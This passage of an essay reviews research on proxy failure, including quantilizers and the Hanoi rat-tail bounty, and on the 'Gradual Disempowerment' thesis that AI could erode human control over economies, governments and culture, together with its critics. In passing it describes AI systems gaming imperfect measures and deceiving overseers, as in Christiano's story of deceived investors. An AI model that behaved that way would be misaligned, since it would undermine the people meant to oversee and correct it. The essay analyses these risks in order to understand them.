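A partner in a law firm can read seven assessments and use judgment, but standard training methods need one score or an equivalent rule, such as OpenAI's weighted signals for GPT-4o. So this remedy is better suited to people overseeing AI systems than to training.

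Thomas and Uminsky also want developers to collect qualitative accounts and to involve the people a system affects. The unease of GPT-4o's testers supports this recommendation. But this approach works only while people can tell that something is wrong, and the deceived investors in Christiano's story can't.

Another approach is to keep the measure but optimize it less. Thomas and Uminsky mention a 2016 proposal of this kind, the quantilizer. The system picks at random from, say, the top 1% of a pool of ordinary actions instead of taking the action with the highest score. Suppose one action in a million in that pool is a disastrous trick that scores extremely well. A full search would eventually find and choose it. The quantilizer would have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it, because discarding the other 99% of actions makes the trick at most a hundred times as likely.

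This approach weakens performance and requires somebody to know which pool of actions is safe. A company that accepted weaker performance would also have to compete with others that didn't.

### One mechanism for rats, brains and peacocks

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) treats failures in very different systems as one phenomenon. Its first case is colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid rat catchers for each tail. Tailless rats soon appeared in the streets, presumably because the catchers had let them live to breed, and some people set up rat farms.

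John and colleagues argue that the same pressure appears whenever a system rewards or selects by an imperfect stand-in for its goal. A peahen can't inspect a male's health, so she judges by his tail, and over generations males put more of their resources into tails without any intent to cheat. Evolution is a closer parallel to machine training than a police precinct is, because evolution and training both keep whatever scores well.

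The researchers also looked for what limits the damage. In an interview published by the University of Bonn (2023), one of them said the pressure doesn't necessarily make a measure useless, and named competitive markets as a constraint. A firm that pays its sales staff for worthless sales should do worse than a competitor that doesn't.

For the 2019 story, knowing what stops proxy failure is more useful than another list of cases. Markets push a firm's internal measures toward profit, but they don't keep profit in line with what customers need. The correction can also be slow, since Wells Fargo remained one of the country's largest banks throughout the years when employees were gaming its measures.

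A theory broad enough to cover both rat catchers and peacocks is little help in predicting how severe the failure will be in a particular AI system. One of the commentaries published with the article also questioned its main example. The commentator argued that the French had built sewers that were ideal for rats, as part of an exploitative project to create a model France in Asia. On this view, the tail count was a minor part of the problem, and a more accurate count would not have fixed the rest.

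### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning on a much larger scale. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people have some explicit control, through voting and consumer choice, and partly because these systems need people in order to function. If AI takes over the work, the systems will no longer need people, and people may then lose their explicit control too. The paper calls the result gradual disempowerment, a loss of human influence over society that requires neither a sudden takeover nor plotting by AI systems.

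The argument about government relies on older social science. The sociologist Charles Tilly described how European rulers had to bargain with their subjects for the taxes and soldiers they needed for their wars. The political scientist Margaret Levi studied how rulers' need for revenue limits what they can do. Rentier states, which live on oil or other resources, provide a comparison, because a government that doesn't depend on its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them.

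Suppose a government collects 80% of its revenue from people's work, so a general strike threatens most of its budget. If AI companies later provide 95% of the revenue, the same strike threatens at most 5%. Citizens still have the legal right to strike, but the government would lose little revenue by ignoring them.

Kulveit and colleagues also use Michael Lipsky's research on "street-level bureaucrats," the police officers, teachers and welfare clerks who decide how a policy works in practice. A government can do only what enough of these people are willing to do, a limit that doesn't apply to software unless someone builds it in.

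Culture depends on people in a similar way. Historically, an idea that made its followers starve or stop working would have died out with them. Once AI systems can create and spread ideas, and the economy no longer depends on people's work, harmful ideas can survive more easily. The three systems also affect one another. Companies that replace workers with AI gain money they can use to influence governments and public opinion in favor of further replacement.

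Part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument repeats Christiano's story. They write that where existing systems already reward outcomes people don't want, AI may pursue those outcomes more aggressively. But the rest of what they describe would happen even with perfect measurement. English ministers cared about waiting times partly because patients vote and hospitals can't run without staff. A government that didn't need votes or staff could have perfect waiting-time figures and no reason to act on them.

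The argument also fits Clarke's Māori example better than a theory of bad metrics does, because the British needed the Māori less as the colony grew.

The evidence from rentier states is suggestive but limited. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. That gives some hope that arrangements made in advance can last. Modern states also support many people who don't work. When a commenter on a later essay by Kulveit asked why, someone replied that workers care about relatives who can't work. That explanation is less reassuring if hardly anybody works, because those relatives' families would have no leverage either.

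Kulveit and colleagues admit that they have no concrete plan for preventing any of this.

### The same complaint again

Critics said the problem was old. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen called the paper one of the smarter arguments he had seen, but he was very far from convinced. "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" he asked. He expected lasting checks and balances because he saw no reason why AI systems in China and America would collude against people. He added that any individual already has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, yet societies hardly ever unite this way.

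Kulveit and colleagues don't assume collusion, so Cowen's demand for a model of collusion misses much of their argument. Cowen's lone individual is safer than his bargaining power suggests, partly because employers, shops and political parties all want something from him. Kulveit and colleagues examine what happens when those institutions no longer want anything from him.

In the forum discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a commenter objected that bureaucracies and corporations had long been disempowering people. One of the paper's authors replied that those organizations still depend on humans, so they can do only what humans can think of and are willing to carry out. The commenter accepted that the full paper covered this, but still thought the process was the same until its last step. The commenter also thought people had benefited from systems that were never well aligned with them,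 such as economies that maximize GDP and ignore inequality. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a later reply, also questions whether institutions were aligned with people in the first place.

The authors are right that­ losing the last human participants is a real change, even if everything before it is familiar.

It also changes what people can do about the problem, because today a clerk can slow a bad policy by refusing to carry out an order.

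In a reply to Kulveit's post of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett used history to argue that humans losing relative power to AI might be acceptable. He pointed out that the aristocracy lost relative power in the industrial revolution and that people generally don't regret this. But aristocrats lost power to other people, in a society that still needed humans. Barnett was asking about the impartial good of everyone, and "everyone" could include the AI systems. No historical case can settle whether their gains would make up for human losses.

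Other people treated familiarity as an advantage. BlueDot Impact's *Gradual Disempowerment Summary*, a teaching text, begins with social media algorithms that already decide what people see and asks readers to imagine the trend continuing.

### Kulveit on why people look away

Kulveit wrote in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025) that intelligent listeners kept avoiding the central argument in similar ways during the year and a half he had spent discussing these risks.

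In the "shell game," people move the problem to a part of society they aren't discussing. When told that workers will lose economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute wealth. When told that the state may become unresponsive, they appeal to culture and democratic institutions. Each answer is reasonable alone, but all of these systems weaken at once because they all become less dependent on humans. Kulveit saw this most often among specialists in one of the systems.

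In the "flinch," listeners turn to a more familiar subject, sometimes by deciding that they have heard the argument before. For example, they decide that Kulveit is merely "retelling Paul's story about influence-seeking patterns," meaning Part II of Christiano's essay. So by 2025 some alignment researchers thought the 2019 story made a newer argument redundant. Others told Kulveit that future AI systems would solve the problem. He also thought this risk was inconvenient because careers and funding in AI safety were built around other risks.

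Hardly anyone discussing the 2019 essay expressed the belief that somebody else was handling the problem. The shell game Kulveit describes is the closest these debates come to that belief. But his evidence is his own recollection of conversations, and he ends by admitting that he doesn't know what is really going on.

Commenters offered simpler explanations than Kulveit's. One had read the summary, found the scenario unlikely and stopped. Another thought people had too much to read, and predicted that making the arguments 50% better would win few converts, while a recommendation from somebody prestigious would win many. A third found the risk too vague to work on and wanted detailed examples of how it might unfold. These explanations are at least as plausible, and they would apply to most long papers about the future.

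### Would aligned AI prevent it?

The most persistent objection came from a critic in the forum discussion, who argued that if each AI system faithfully served its user, shareholders and officials would ask their systems whether they were about to lose control, and would act on the answer. One author replied that good advice might not stop a race to the bottom. A second author doubted that powerful people have that much freedom, since chief executives and prime ministers often serve their institutions as much as they direct them.

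The critic thought the disagreement depended partly on whether keeping AI under human control has a one-time cost or a continuing one. Suppose two groups start out equally rich and only one insists on human control. Its share of their combined wealth would then be:

| | It loses 10% once | It falls another 10% behind every year |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 47% | 47% |
| After 20 years | 47% | 11% |
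| After 50 years | 47% | 0.5% |

The figures are invented, but they show how two people can agree about the first year and disagree completely about the outcome. Nobody has measured which column is more accurate.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* praises the point about culture but finds the argument most convincing where AI is misaligned or a few people gain power. The essay's economic section argues that some humans would remain in charge, because owners of capital would still receive income and governments would still collect taxes. In the forum discussion, one of the paper's authors conceded that they should perhaps have included human power grabs. Most people would be only slightly better off under a few owners than with no humans in charge.

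Jedlička's sociological critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), argues that Kulveit and colleagues use social science only superficially and should draw more on the older work. Jedlička says they describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that might slow it, such as political movements, strikes and changes in how people interpret AI. The paper also cites Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to. Expectations about AI could likewise cause upheaval before the technology does.

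This criticism is fair, because the theory deals at length with institutions but says little about the people fighting over them. But opposition can fail, and Christiano's story already includes populist movements whose reforms are poorly directed. The argument from dependence also implies that resistance works best early, while a strike can still do damage.

### Why the later paper traveled further

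*Gradual Disempowerment* reached people the 2019 essay mostly had not. Kulveit and colleagues published a version of it in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. A risk-modeling paper, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), includes gradual loss of control among its scenarios, though its example focuses on people who lose their jobs and can't afford to live. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had asked in 2019 whether Christiano was describing current events, called *Gradual Disempowerment* "excellent all around" in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*.

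The later paper seems to have spread further than Christiano's essay, but it is less clear that alignment researchers liked it better. LessWrong voters had ranked Christiano's essay at the top of their review, while Kulveit complained that people kept avoiding his argument.

The older social science probably explains little of this. In the forum discussion, readers mostly argued about alignment, competition and who would own the AI systems. One reader welcomed rentier states as a concrete example and wanted more like it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also drew heavily on older scholarship in 2018, without setting off a comparable debate about society losing control. The scholarship may have helped with academic reviewers, but the conference format and the six named authors may have helped too.

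Readers' responses are better evidence that the argument mattered. They picked out claims in the paper that Christiano had not made, particularly that culture has so far had to keep people alive and productive. The critic who doubted the paper's main conclusion also thought the difference between its story and a failure of measurement was important, so that critic, at least, didn't treat the paper as a restatement of Christiano's Part I with more citations.

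AI progress probably explains much of the timing. Jedlička discusses several 2025 accounts of gradual loss of control, including one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which smaller harms accumulate until society collapses. Researchers with different arguments became interested in slow failures around the same time, which suggests a shared cause. They could also have influenced one another, and Jedlička notes that one of the accounts refers directly to the gradual hypothesis.

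Citations of the 2019 essay could help separate these explanations, because its text has stayed the same while AI has improved. If AI progress created the audience, citations should have risen sharply after chatbots became popular and before January 2025. If the newer argument created the audience, citations should have stayed fairly flat until then, and later papers should mostly cite the claim about institutions needing people. Sorting the citations by date and by the claim they support would test this.
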